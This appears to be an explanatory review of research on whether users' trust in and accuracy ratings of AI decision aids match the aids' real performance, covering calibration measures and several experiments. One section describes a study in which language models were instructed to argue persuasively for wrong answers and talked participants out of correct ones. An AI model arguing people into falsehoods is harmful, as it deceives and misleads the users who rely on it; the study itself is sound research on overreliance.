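# Users' Accuracy Ratings of AI Decision Aids and the Aids' Actual Performance

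## What does it mean for trust in an AI decision aid to be calibrated?

An AI decision aid recommends an answer to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a doctor may see a program's diagnosis before making her own, and a border officer may see a face-recognition system's result on whether a traveller matches a passport photograph. Trust in such an aid is calibrated when the user's beliefs about its performance match its actual performance. Overtrust means believing the aid is better than it is, and undertrust means believing it is worse.

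The idea of calibrated trust predates today's AI. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace it to research on how to help operators in workplaces and industry decide when to rely on automation. The usual reference is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which credits the concept to Muir (1987) and to Lee and Moray (1994). One of its opening cases is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See plotted a person's trust against the automation's capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and may lead to misuse (relying on the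 machine for tasks it can't do well). Distrust, now more often called undertrust, lies below it and may lead to disuse.

### The standard experiment

To place a user on that graph, researchers need to know how good the aid is and what the user thinks of it. Most of them get both from some version of what Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, call the judge-advisor paradigm, in which the participant is the judge and the AI is the advisor. In its fullest form it runs like this:

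1. The participant studies a case and answers alone.
2. The aid's recommendation appears.
3. The participant gives a final answer, and is free to keep the first one or change it.
4. After the last case, the participant rates the aid.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. Its 298 participants played staff in a student support office and judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The "AI" was a fixed set of answers, 11 of them right and four wrong. About half the participants answered alone before seeing the AI's recommendation, while the others saw it straight away. Nobody received outcome feedback, which means being told the correct answer after a decision. Participants completed a trust questionnaire at the end.

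Participants give an unaided answer first so that researchers can distinguish following the aid from already agreeing with it. In this experiment, participants agreed with 73% of the recommendations, but when a recommendation contradicted their first answer, they switched to it only 35% of the time. Asking for a first answer also changed how much participants relied on the aid. Those who had to commit to an answer first accepted more of the aid's wrong recommendations than those who did not.

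Other experiments collect unaided answers on one block of cases and aided answers on another. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, showed 160 people pairs of unfamiliar faces and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. Participants judged 40 pairs alone, then another 40 with the decision of a simulated face-recognition system on the screen. This experiment is a good running example because it separated several things that are often all called "trust".

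### Accuracy, trust, reliance and usefulness

*Actual accuracy* is the share of the aid's recommendations that are correct on a stated set of cases, and it applies only to those cases. The real algorithm behind the face-matching experiment got 78 of the 80 pairs right, or 97.5%. To see how people handle errors, the researchers added two more, which lowered the aid's accuracy to 95%, both overall and in the block each participant saw (38 of 40 pairs). *Stated accuracy* is the figure users are told before or during use, which was also 95% in this experiment.

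Measuring an aid's actual accuracy also requires an agreed set of correct answers, which exists for pairs of photographs. Benk and Sokol argue that many of the decisions to which people now apply the idea of calibrated trust have no such set, because the goals and possible outcomes are unclear. In their example, a hiker asks an aid for the shorter path, gets a correct answer, and is then hurt in a storm on a path without shelter. For decisions like this, there may be no true level of performance to compare a user's belief with, and everything below applies only to decisions where there is one.

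*Perceived accuracy* is the user's belief about how often the aid is correct. Before the aided block, Carragher and colleagues asked participants to estimate the system's accuracy from 0 to 100%. The mean estimate was 88% and the median was 95%, the figure stated in the instructions.

*Trust* is the user's attitude towards depending on the aid. The same participants rated their trust in the system at 7.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. In answer to a yes-or-no question, 130 of the 160 said that they trusted it to help them.

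*Reliance* is what the user does with the advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. The system was wrong on two pairs in the aided block. Participants who had said they trusted it accepted nearly half of these errors, compared with about a third among those who had said they did not.

*Perceived usefulness* is the user's belief that the aid improved their own decisions or saved them effort. After the aided block, 14 of the 30 participants who had begun by distrusting the system said that it had helped them. (This is a separate matter from accuracy: a very accurate aid adds little for someone who already knows the answers.)

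Lee and See offer a way to order most of these. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived accuracy is then one of the beliefs underlying trust, and reliance is one possible result of trust. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust a machine but leave it switched off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it is more trouble than it saves. Accuracy ratings and reliance can therefore diverge, and the correlation between them in the student-support experiment was only 0.25.

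Researchers do not always keep the terms apart, and *trust* is the one they blur most. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that trust questionnaires often include items such as whether a system is reliable, which concern the system's qualities as much as the user's attitude. They do not think a clean separation is always possible, or even desirable. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) uses people's estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of their trust in it. This is defensible, since the two tend to rise and fall together. In the face-matching data, trust and estimated accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61, which is substantial but far from perfect.

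The timing of the question matters too. Carragher and colleagues put their questions both before and after the aided block. The earlier answers are mid-experiment ratings, which researchers request before participants have finished all the decisions under study. These ratings capture what participants expect of the aid before they use it. Asking early may also create demand characteristics, cues that let participants guess what a study is testing and adjust their behaviour.

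### Calibration for the aid as a whole

The simplest measure of calibration takes the users' mean estimate and subtracts the actual accuracy:

$$\text{calibration gap} = \text{mean perceived accuracy} - \text{actual accuracy}$$

A positive gap indicates overtrust and a negative one undertrust. For the face-matching system the gap is 88 − 95 = −7 percentage points, so participants on average slightly underrated it.

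The subtraction works only because both numbers are percentages of correct answers. The same participants' trust rating of 7.5 out of 10 does not mean "75% accurate", so subtracting 95 from it would be meaningless. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that calibration is a relation between trust and capability, yet many studies measure only trust, with one global self-report. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed the field in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, and 96 of more than 1,000 papers met their criteria. They excluded any study that only compared trust with and without, for example, an explanation. If nobody has established how capable the system is, a rise in trust might be an improvement or a mistake.

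One can try to put trust and capability on a common scale. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that computes a trust score for the user and a trustworthiness score for the machine, each between 0 and 1, and subtracts one from the other. The user counts as well calibrated if the difference stays within a chosen threshold, which a designer can tighten where the stakes are high. But the user's score combines how often the user accepts the output (about 85% of the weight) with self-reported ratings (about 15%), while the machine's score depends on a human observer's judgements of events in the conversation, so a gap of 0.1 between them is hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues traced two of the three faults they found in their system to the decision to compare two summary scores. Most of these problems go away if the aid's answers can be checked against an answer key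 and users are asked to estimate its accuracy as a percentage.

The mean of users' estimates can match an aid's accuracy even when no user's estimate does. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and half its users estimate its accuracy at 60% and the other half at 100%. The mean estimate is 80%, the same as the aid's actual accuracy, but every user is off by 20 points.

### Calibration answer by answer

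The user of a decision aid decides whether to depend on it each time it makes a recommendation, whereas a passenger in a self-driving car more or less decides once. Some researchers therefore ask users about each recommendation separately. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed each participant 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct.

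Judgements of this kind are calibrated if, among all the answers to which users give an 80% chance, 80% are in fact correct, and likewise for every other percentage. The common measure of how far they fall short is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

To compute it, one sorts the judgements into bins by the probability the user gave, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. The symbols are as follows:

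- $M$ is the number of bins, all of equal width, and $m$ is the number of a particular bin.
- $N$ is the total number of judgements.
- $B_m$ is the set of judgements in bin $m$, and $|B_m|$ is how many there are.
- $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average probability that users gave in that bin.
- $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of the aid's answers in that bin that were correct.

Each bin thus contributes the distance between belief and fact, weighted by its share of the judgements. Zero is perfect.

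Suppose a user judges 100 answers, giving 50 of them a 90% chance of being correct and the other 50 a 50% chance. In each group, 35 answers (70%) turn out to be correct. Her average estimate equals the aid's actual accuracy of 70%, so the overall gap is zero, but only because her overconfidence about the first group cancels out her underconfidence about the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) includes both errors and equals 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.7| = 0.2. It doesn't show the direction of the errors because it uses absolute values.

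Forty judgements spread over several bins leave very few in each, so Steyvers and colleagues computed the ECE for whole groups of participants, and a group's ECE may not describe any individual in it. The term ECE can also refer to different calculations. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), participants saw the AI's own confidence score and judged its answer "correct" or "wrong", without giving probabilities. The bins are levels of the AI's displayed confidence, and perceived accuracy is the proportion of trials in a bin on which participants judged the AI correct.

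### Perfect calibration without discrimination

Now suppose that an aid is right on 80 of 100 cases, and that a user says "80% likely to be right" every time. All her judgements fall into one bin, where the average estimate and the accuracy are both 0.80, so the ECE is zero and so is the gap for the aid as a whole. She is perfectly calibrated by these two measures, even though she can't tell which 20 recommendations are wrong.

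She lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell the aid's correct recommendations from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* about a language model's confidence in its own answers: a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

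A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that the user rated a randomly chosen correct recommendation higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score is 1. The user who always says 80% gives every recommendation the same rating, so every pair is a tie and her AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

A user can also be poorly calibrated but distinguish perfectly between correct and wrong recommendations. Suppose a second user of the same aid says 65% for each of the 80 correct recommendations and 45% for each of the 20 wrong ones. Her AUC is 1, but her ECE is 0.37, and her average rating of 61% is 19 points too low. If each case has only two possible answers and she follows the aid only when she rates it above 50%, she gets all 100 cases right, while the perfectly calibrated user who follows the aid every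 time gets 80.

Real users are much closer to the first of these people. When Steyvers and colleagues showed participants the models' ordinary explanations, the participants' AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scores, which participants did not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. People can do better when they see a useful signal and learn to read it from outcome feedback. In the condition of Li and Steyvers' experiment where the AI's confidence was a straightforward guide, participants at first accepted 72% of its correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. By the last ten of 50 trials, they accepted 90% and 18%.

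In the face-matching experiment, 37 participants matched the system's accuracy in the aided block, judging 38 of 40 pairs correctly. Eight of them accepted all of the system's decisions. Another eight caught both of its errors but overruled it on two pairs where it was right.

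## How do users judge an aid's accuracy?

Users rarely see an aid's full record, so they judge its accuracy from whatever evidence they have. This may be a figure someone gave them, the correct answers if they learn them, how often the aid agrees with them, or a memorable error. Agreement is a particularly poor guide for people who know little about the subject, who are also the most likely to want an aid.

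### Stated accuracy

Before people first use an aid, a stated accuracy figure may be the only information they have for judging it. The typical participant in the face-matching experiment repeated the stated figure as their own rating, which was correct because the figure was true.

A stated accuracy can also raise users' trust when it is no better than chance. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes a deception-detection task in which participants saw a machine's predictions with different statements of its accuracy. Their trust generally declined as the stated figure fell from 87%. But they still trusted a machine with a stated accuracy of 50% more than one with no stated accuracy, even though guessing between the two possible answers, deceptive or not, would also be right 50% of the time.

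Most of this effect disappeared when the statement came with a frequency explanation, which restates the percentage as a count of cases (such as five right out of ten). Trust was then almost the same as with no statement. The effect seems to occur partly because people don't work out what a percentage implies. They may also take a figure of any size as a sign that somebody has tested the aid.

Stated accuracy matters less once people have used the aid. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants reported more trust in systems introduced as highly accurate, but the difference shrank when they experienced lower accuracy. They needed some way to notice wrong answers to experience this.

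### Outcome feedback

The most direct way is outcome feedback, which lets a user simply keep a tally: an aid that got 18 of 20 cases right would score 90%. (Even a perfect tally is a rough guide to future cases. With 18 right out of 20, the aid's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.)

Li and Steyvers model a running estimate that the user corrects after each outcome, rather than a tally. In each of 50 trials, an AI said which colour of dots was most numerous in a one-second animation. The colours had equal numbers, so the 200 participants had only the AI's displayed confidence to go on. The AI was right half the time. For one group, its confidence was a straightforward guide. For the other three, it was too high, too low, or reversed, so that higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong.

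The model starts from how a user turns displayed confidence into a belief about whether the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t\,\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $t$ is the number of the trial.
- $c_t$ is the confidence the AI displays, and $v_t$ is the user's own estimate of the probability that the AI is right.
- $b_t$ is baseline trust. It raises or lowers the estimate at every level of displayed confidence.
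- $w_t$ is sensitivity to confidence. At zero the user ignores the displayed figure, and below zero the user reads it backwards.

The logarithms put both probabilities on a scale where 50% is zero. If $b_t = 0$ and $w_t = 1$, the user takes the AI's confidence at face value.

After each trial the user finds out whether the AI was right ($g_t = 1$) or wrong ($g_t = 0$). The difference between outcome and expectation, $\delta_t = g_t - v_t$, is the prediction error, and the user shifts both quantities in proportion to it:

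$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,\delta_t \qquad\qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,\delta_t\,\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much the user updates after one outcome. Each rate has one value when the AI is right and another when it is wrong. Psychologists call this kind of updating a Rescorla–Wagner rule.

On average, participants began with a baseline trust of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.69. When the AI displays 90% confidence, a user with those values gives it an 89% chance of being right. If it is wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. Li and Steyvers estimated that the overconfident group's learning rates for errors were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. At those rates, the user's baseline trust drops to 0.19 and sensitivity to 0.59, and the next time the AI displays 90%, the user gives it an 82% chance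 of being right. Had the AI been right the first time, the prediction error would have been only 0.11. Someone who already thinks well of an aid therefore tends to learn much more from an error than from another success.

Participants learned quickly. In the three groups where higher confidence meant higher accuracy, they judged between 55% and 62% of the first ten trials correctly and between 86% and 88% of the last ten. In the model, baseline trust accounts for much of the change. At a displayed confidence of 50%, the fitted estimate of the AI's chance of being right fell from 65% to 13% in the overconfident group and rose from 64% to 92% in the underconfident group.

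Participants found reversed confidence much harder to learn. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of them never really learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. These non-learners ended with a sensitivity of almost zero. They had stopped believing the displayed confidence but had not learned to interpret it in reverse.

All this happened under very favourable conditions. Feedback was immediate and unambiguous, participants earned a cent for each correct judgement, and the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have scored 97%. The model matched 75% of individual judgements, compared with 50% for guessing.

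### Agreement with the user's own answers

Without feedback, a user can still compare the aid's answers with her own and treat agreement as a sign that the aid is right. To see how well this works, consider questions with two possible answers. Let $p$ be the user's accuracy and $q$ the aid's, and suppose their errors are independent, meaning that the aid is equally likely to be wrong whether the user is right or wrong.

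The two agree if both are right, which happens with probability $pq$. They also agree if both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give, and this has probability $(1-p)(1-q)$. So

$$\text{agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

The table gives the rate of agreement for several users and aids.

| User's accuracy | Aid 60% accurate | Aid 90% accurate | Aid 100% accurate |
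|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 58% | 60% |
| 80% | 56% | 74% | 80% |
| 100% | 60% | 90% | 100% |

A user who is right 60% of the time agrees with a 90% accurate aid on 58% of questions. If she judges the aid's accuracy by how often it agrees with her, she underrates it by 32 points. Even a perfect aid would look only 60% accurate to her, so she can never discover by this method that an aid is better than she is. A user who is guessing agrees with every aid half the time, so she can't use agreement to tell a good aid from a bad one.

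By the second form of the equation, each extra percentage point of the aid's accuracy adds only $2p-1$ points of agreement, which is 0.2 for the 60% accurate user. If a 90% accurate aid replaced a 60% accurate one, she would agree with it on about one more question in every 20, and she would probably not notice.

In principle, she could correct for this if she knew her own accuracy. If she knew that she was right 60% of the time, she could calculate the aid's accuracy as (0.58 − 0.40) / 0.20 = 0.90, or 90%. If she mistakenly believed she was right 80% of the time, the same method would give 63%.

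*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) uses this equation to show why simple agreement underrates good advisors. It proposes that people instead give agreement more weight on questions where they are sure of their own answer. If an advisor disagrees with someone who is 80% sure, that person can infer that the advisor has a 20% chance of being right, but a person who is guessing can't infer anything.

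Suppose the 60% accurate user knows the answers to 20 questions out of 100 and guesses the other 80. The 90% accurate aid agrees with her on 18 of the 20 and on about 40 of the 80, so they again agree on 58% overall. If she counts only the 20 she is sure of, and she really does know those answers, she gets the right figure, 90%.

Pescetelli and Yeung asked participants to decide which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots. After each participant answered, a virtual advisor gave its opinion. The four advisors each had a photograph and a recorded human voice, so participants were judging what looked like people rather than software. In the first experiment, two advisors were 80% accurate and two were 60% accurate, and their errors were independent of the participant's. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 70% of the time. By the equation, participants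 would then agree with the better advisors on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%.

Across all 46 participants, trust ratings were higher for the more accurate advisors, and the effect did not differ detectably between participants with and without outcome feedback. Among the 23 without feedback, the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07) after 100 encounters with each advisor. So people may be able to detect an eight-point difference in agreement, but only with a lot of practice.

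In the second experiment, the advisors' errors were no longer independent of the participant's. If a participant gets seven of ten trials right, two of the advisors each agree with an average of 5.5 of the right answers and differ only in how often they agree with the three wrong ones. One agrees with an average of 0.5 wrong answers, which makes it 80% accurate with 60% agreement. The other agrees with 2.5, which makes it 60% accurate with 80% agreement.

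Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisors who agreed with them more, and the ratings showed no effect of accuracy. With feedback, accuracy had a larger effect than agreement, but participants still rated equally accurate advisors higher when they agreed with them more.

Shared errors are probably common, since a blurred photograph is hard for both people and programs. These errors lead users to overestimate the aid's accuracy, the opposite of the error in the table. If a user and an aid are both 60% accurate and fail on exactly the same questions, they always agree, so the aid looks perfect to the user.

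The equation also assumes that the user answers before seeing the recommendation, since otherwise the user would agree almost automatically. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* mentions research in which non-expert annotators often accepted incorrect labels and so overestimated the systems' accuracy.

### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used four experiments to test whether users notice when an aid is very inaccurate. They instructed language models to argue for particular answers, right or wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with the assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

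On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The share of participants who switched to its side measures how much they relied on it by then.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in Experiment 2 never did. Participants in Experiment 4 were adults recruited online, and they also received feedback. Afterwards, participants rated the assistant from 1 to 7 on several items. The "incorrect" item, a rating of how often the assistant had said things that were wrong, comes closest to perceived accuracy. For the "reliable" item, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's recommendations in a real situation.

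| Experiment | Right on the first four | Switched on the fifth | "Reliable" | "Incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, feedback | 4 | 95% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 1, feedback | 2 | 80% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 1, feedback | 0 | 61% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 2, no feedback | 4 | 90% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 2, no feedback | 2 | 88% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 2, no feedback | 0 | 89% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 4, feedback | 4 | 90% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 4, feedback | 2 | 55% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

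With feedback, users' reliance on the assistant and their ratings of it both followed its record. Even so, after the assistant had been wrong four times in a row, 61% of the students in Experiment 1 switched to its answer on the fifth question. They had been very unsure about that question, but 61% is clearly higher than the 40% or so that Jones and colleagues estimate would have switched by chance. The students also could not tell why the assistant was so often wrong. They thought it about equally likely that it had made honest errors (5.7) and that somebody had instructed it to mislead them (5.9).

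The always-correct assistant in Experiment 1 scored only 4.1 on the "reliable" item, practically the midpoint of the scale. This score is weak evidence of severe undertrust. The item asks about following advice in real life, which depends on more than accuracy on quiz questions. In addition, the assistant was always correct only on the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued for a wrong answer in 24 of the 40 analyzed conversations and persuaded the student in 96% of those. Most of these students therefore rated the assistant just after learning that it had talked them out of a correct answer.

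Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference to reliance, and between 88% and 90% switched in every condition. The agreement equation helps explain why. The researchers had picked the first four questions so that each participant had originally got two right and two wrong. The assistant agreed with exactly two of the four answers whatever its accuracy, so every participant was in the same position as the guessing user in the table above.

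Participants' confidence didn't help them judge the aid either, because the researchers chose the questions that participants had answered most confidently, both right and wrong. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may have prevented the kind of learning that Pescetelli and Yeung found. A less controlled design might not have helped much, though. Participants averaged 49% on the original 30 questions, so they could have learned almost nothing from whether the aid agreed with them. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so even their confident answers would have been a poor standard for judging the aid.

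The ratings in Experiment 2 reflected accuracy somewhat better. Participants rated the always-correct assistant as less incorrect (3.0) than the other two (4.0 each), but they did not distinguish the assistant that was wrong half the time from the one that was wrong every time. The differences on the "reliable" item were not significant.

Jones and colleagues offer two explanations for why these error estimates varied when reliance did not. Participants may have sensed that the assistant was unreliable, but too weakly to change what they did. Or they may have based their ratings on their own earlier behaviour. When the assistant disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they switched to its answer 83% of the time with the always-correct assistant, but only 53% of the time with the always-wrong one. Someone who remembered rejecting its advice could reasonably conclude that it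 had often been wrong. The rating would then again measure how much participants agreed with the assistant, this time after the conversation.

Experiment 3 gives some reason to be cautious about the difference in ratings. It repeated the comparison with 420 students, randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. The last question was now a harder test of the assistant's influence, because the participant had already answered it correctly and with great confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of participants abandoned their correct answer when the assistant had a perfect record, and 21% did so when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

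This time, estimates of how often the assistant was wrong tracked its actual error rate only among participants who received feedback. Those without feedback still rated the always-wrong assistant as less persuasive and more deceptive, so they had noticed some difference that their error estimates did not reflect.

Other participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint stating the supposedly correct answer. Far fewer of them switched, but feedback had a similar effect. With feedback, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had all been right and 6% if they had all been wrong, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. People can evidently learn from an aid's record without conversing with it, and a conversation does not make up for a lack of feedback.

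Experiment 4 compared language models with human advisors, who were other participants. The human advisors gained little from a good record. Those who had answered all four earlier questions correctly persuaded 51% of participants on the last question, compared with 45% for those who had answered two correctly. Yet participants gave similar estimates of how often the always-correct advisors had been wrong (2.8 for humans and 2.4 for models), but rated the humans lower on "reliable" (4.3, against 5.4 for the models). Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisors often explained correct answers badly and so got less credit for them. People can thus be much readier to follow one advisor than another even when they think the two are about equally accurate.

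Participants mostly began with high trust in the models and lost it when feedback exposed errors. On the first question of Experiment 4, before participants had any feedback on the models' accuracy, 83% of those who disagreed with the models switched to the models' answer. Because this rate was already high, an always-correct model had little room to raise it.

The exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for ordinary decision aids, which are not wrong every time and are not usually instructed to argue for wrong answers. The participants also had no financial incentive to be accurate. Ratings are not always more sensitive to accuracy than behaviour is. In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, when participants received no feedback, their ratings did not vary with the advisors' accuracy, but the more accurate advisors influenced their answers somewhat more.

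### Errors that stand out

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether users weigh every error equally, as a simple tally does, regardless of when it happens or how severe it is. They showed 364 people 14 images each, all labeled by an AI. Participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. They said whether they agreed with each label and then saw the correct one.

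The AI made either one error or none. The error came on the first image, on the last or at a random point, and it was either severe or minor, according to earlier ratings by 117 other people. It was always a false alarm, in which the AI labelled something harmless as dangerous. Everyone who saw an error therefore saw the AI get 13 of 14 images right, or 93%. Their average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was as follows.

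| Severity condition | No error | Error first | Error at random | Error last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3.40 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| Minor | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 |

Minor errors made practically no difference. Severe ones lowered trust, especially on the last image. (The two error-free groups differed by 0.14 although neither saw an error, which gives some idea of how much these averages vary by chance.)

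The evidence that timing matters is weaker than the table suggests. When Freel and colleagues left out the error-free groups, the effects of severity and timing were both only just significant (p = 0.043 and 0.047). Late errors tended to matter more when they were severe, but this was not significant (p = 0.08). The significant differences between individual groups all came from the military scenario. They were between groups that saw a severe final error and groups that saw a minor error or none, never between a severe final error and a severe error on the first image. Earlier robot experiments reviewed by Freel and colleagues also conflict. In one, failures at the end of a task damaged trust most, and in another, severe errors at the beginning did.

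A simple updating rule could plausibly explain recency, the tendency for late events to count for more. In a simpler version of Li and Steyvers' rule, the user keeps one overall estimate of the aid's accuracy and after each outcome moves it a fifth of the way towards 100% if the aid was right, or towards 0% if it was wrong. Suppose she starts at 90% and sees 14 cases with one error, a record that is 93% correct. She ends at 80% if the error comes last, but at 98% if it comes first, because the 13 successes that follow almost completely offset it.

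But this would apply to minor errors as well, and in the experiment trust was, if anything, slightly higher when a minor error came last than when it came first. Either people barely count a minor error as an error, or a running estimate is not the main cause of these scores.

Freel and colleagues measured trust, which, unlike accuracy, depends partly on how serious the AI's errors are. Their questionnaire asked whether the AI was competent, whether it was risky to use, and whether it would act in the user's interest. One participant who did not trust the AI wrote, "It was accurate overall but its mistakes were serious and unacceptable." A researcher who used the trust score as a measure of perceived accuracy would wrongly conclude that this participant thought the AI was often wrong.

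## How close are accuracy ratings to the aid's actual accuracy?

A user who reasons well can still rate an aid's accuracy wrongly if she lacks the information to get it right. A fair test of her judgment therefore compares her rating with the one a rational participant would give from the same information.

### What a rational participant could know

Suppose that an aid is right 80% of the time in the long run, and that a participant sees it handle 20 cases and learns the correct answer to each. It should get about 16 right, but it may have a lucky or unlucky run. If $a$ is the aid's long-run accuracy and $n$ the number of cases, the share it gets right has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of

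$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.09$$

or 9 percentage points. If many participants each see a different 20 cases, keep a perfect tally and report it honestly, about a fifth of them will put the aid's accuracy at 70% or lower, and another fifth will put it at 90% or higher.

A participant's estimate may also differ from the aid's record because she started with a reasonable expectation. Suppose she expects 70% accuracy and gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed cases. If she then sees the aid get 16 of 20 cases right, her estimate should be (7 + 16) / (10 + 20), or 77%. That is 3 points below the aid's record of 80%, even though she reasoned correctly.

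Luck in which cases a participant sees can't explain every inaccurate rating. It mostly cancels out when researchers average over many people who saw different cases, and it shrinks to under 4 points for someone who sees 120 cases. It has no effect if the researchers fix the aid's record in advance and compare ratings with that record. But a participant who receives no outcome feedback and isn't told the aid's accuracy has very little basis for a rating, unless she knows the subject well enough to check the answers herself.

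Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to identify the best one. In one of their examples, participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights with help from an aid that predicts delays. They know that the aid is 80% accurate but aren't told how common delays are.

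How often the aid's warnings are right depends on how many flights are late. Suppose the aid correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, 80% of its warnings are right. If only 10% are late, then out of every 100 flights it correctly flags 8 of the 10 late ones and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 punctual ones, so only 31% of its warnings are right. Heeding every warning is therefore sensible only if delays are common, and participants don't know whether they are.

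Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision. The other seven of the 46 dealt only with perceptions, including perceived accuracy, or with matters of taste, so the count doesn't directly cover accuracy ratings. But a wrong rating, likewise, is evidence of poor judgement only if the participant could have arrived at the right one.

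In some experiments, it isn't clear which rating would be right. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers often told participants how accurate an aid was on one set of cases, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. In an extreme example, from *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 390 participants used two supposed AI systems to spot computer-generated faces. The researchers told them that one system wrongly flagged 3% of real images as synthetic and that the other wrongly flagged 30%. In fact, both systems flagged half of the real images and half of the synthetic ones, so they were no better than chance. Average trust was 3.75 out of 7 for the system with the better stated figure and 3.62 for the other. Participants may have given these low scores because they unreasonably doubted the stated figures,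 or because they rightly suspected something was wrong.

### Do ratings rise when accuracy rises?

Users' ratings can rise whenever an aid's accuracy rises and still be too high or too low, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows when the temperature rises. Whether ratings rise with accuracy and whether they match it are therefore best treated as separate questions.

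The clearest evidence that users' ratings respond to an aid's accuracy comes from experiments that compare a good aid with a mediocre one. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid called the Recommender advised them, and after each mission they learned whether its advice had been correct. It was correct on 90% of missions for some participants and 65% for the others. At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on six items, such as "I trust the Recommender". The average was 3.14 for the better aid and 2.30 for the worse one.

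That is a large difference, but individual ratings varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 0.7 in both groups. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen user of the better aid would have given a lower trust score than a randomly chosen user of the worse aid about one time in five.

Some of the difference may also come from the instructions, which described the better aid as "highly reliable" and the worse one as "only reasonably reliable". The 65% and 90% figures are also lower than the aid's actual accuracy as defined here, because Gegoff and colleagues counted a mission as reliable only if the Recommender both chose the right vehicle and gave accurate information about it. Sometimes it chose the right vehicle based on faulty information.

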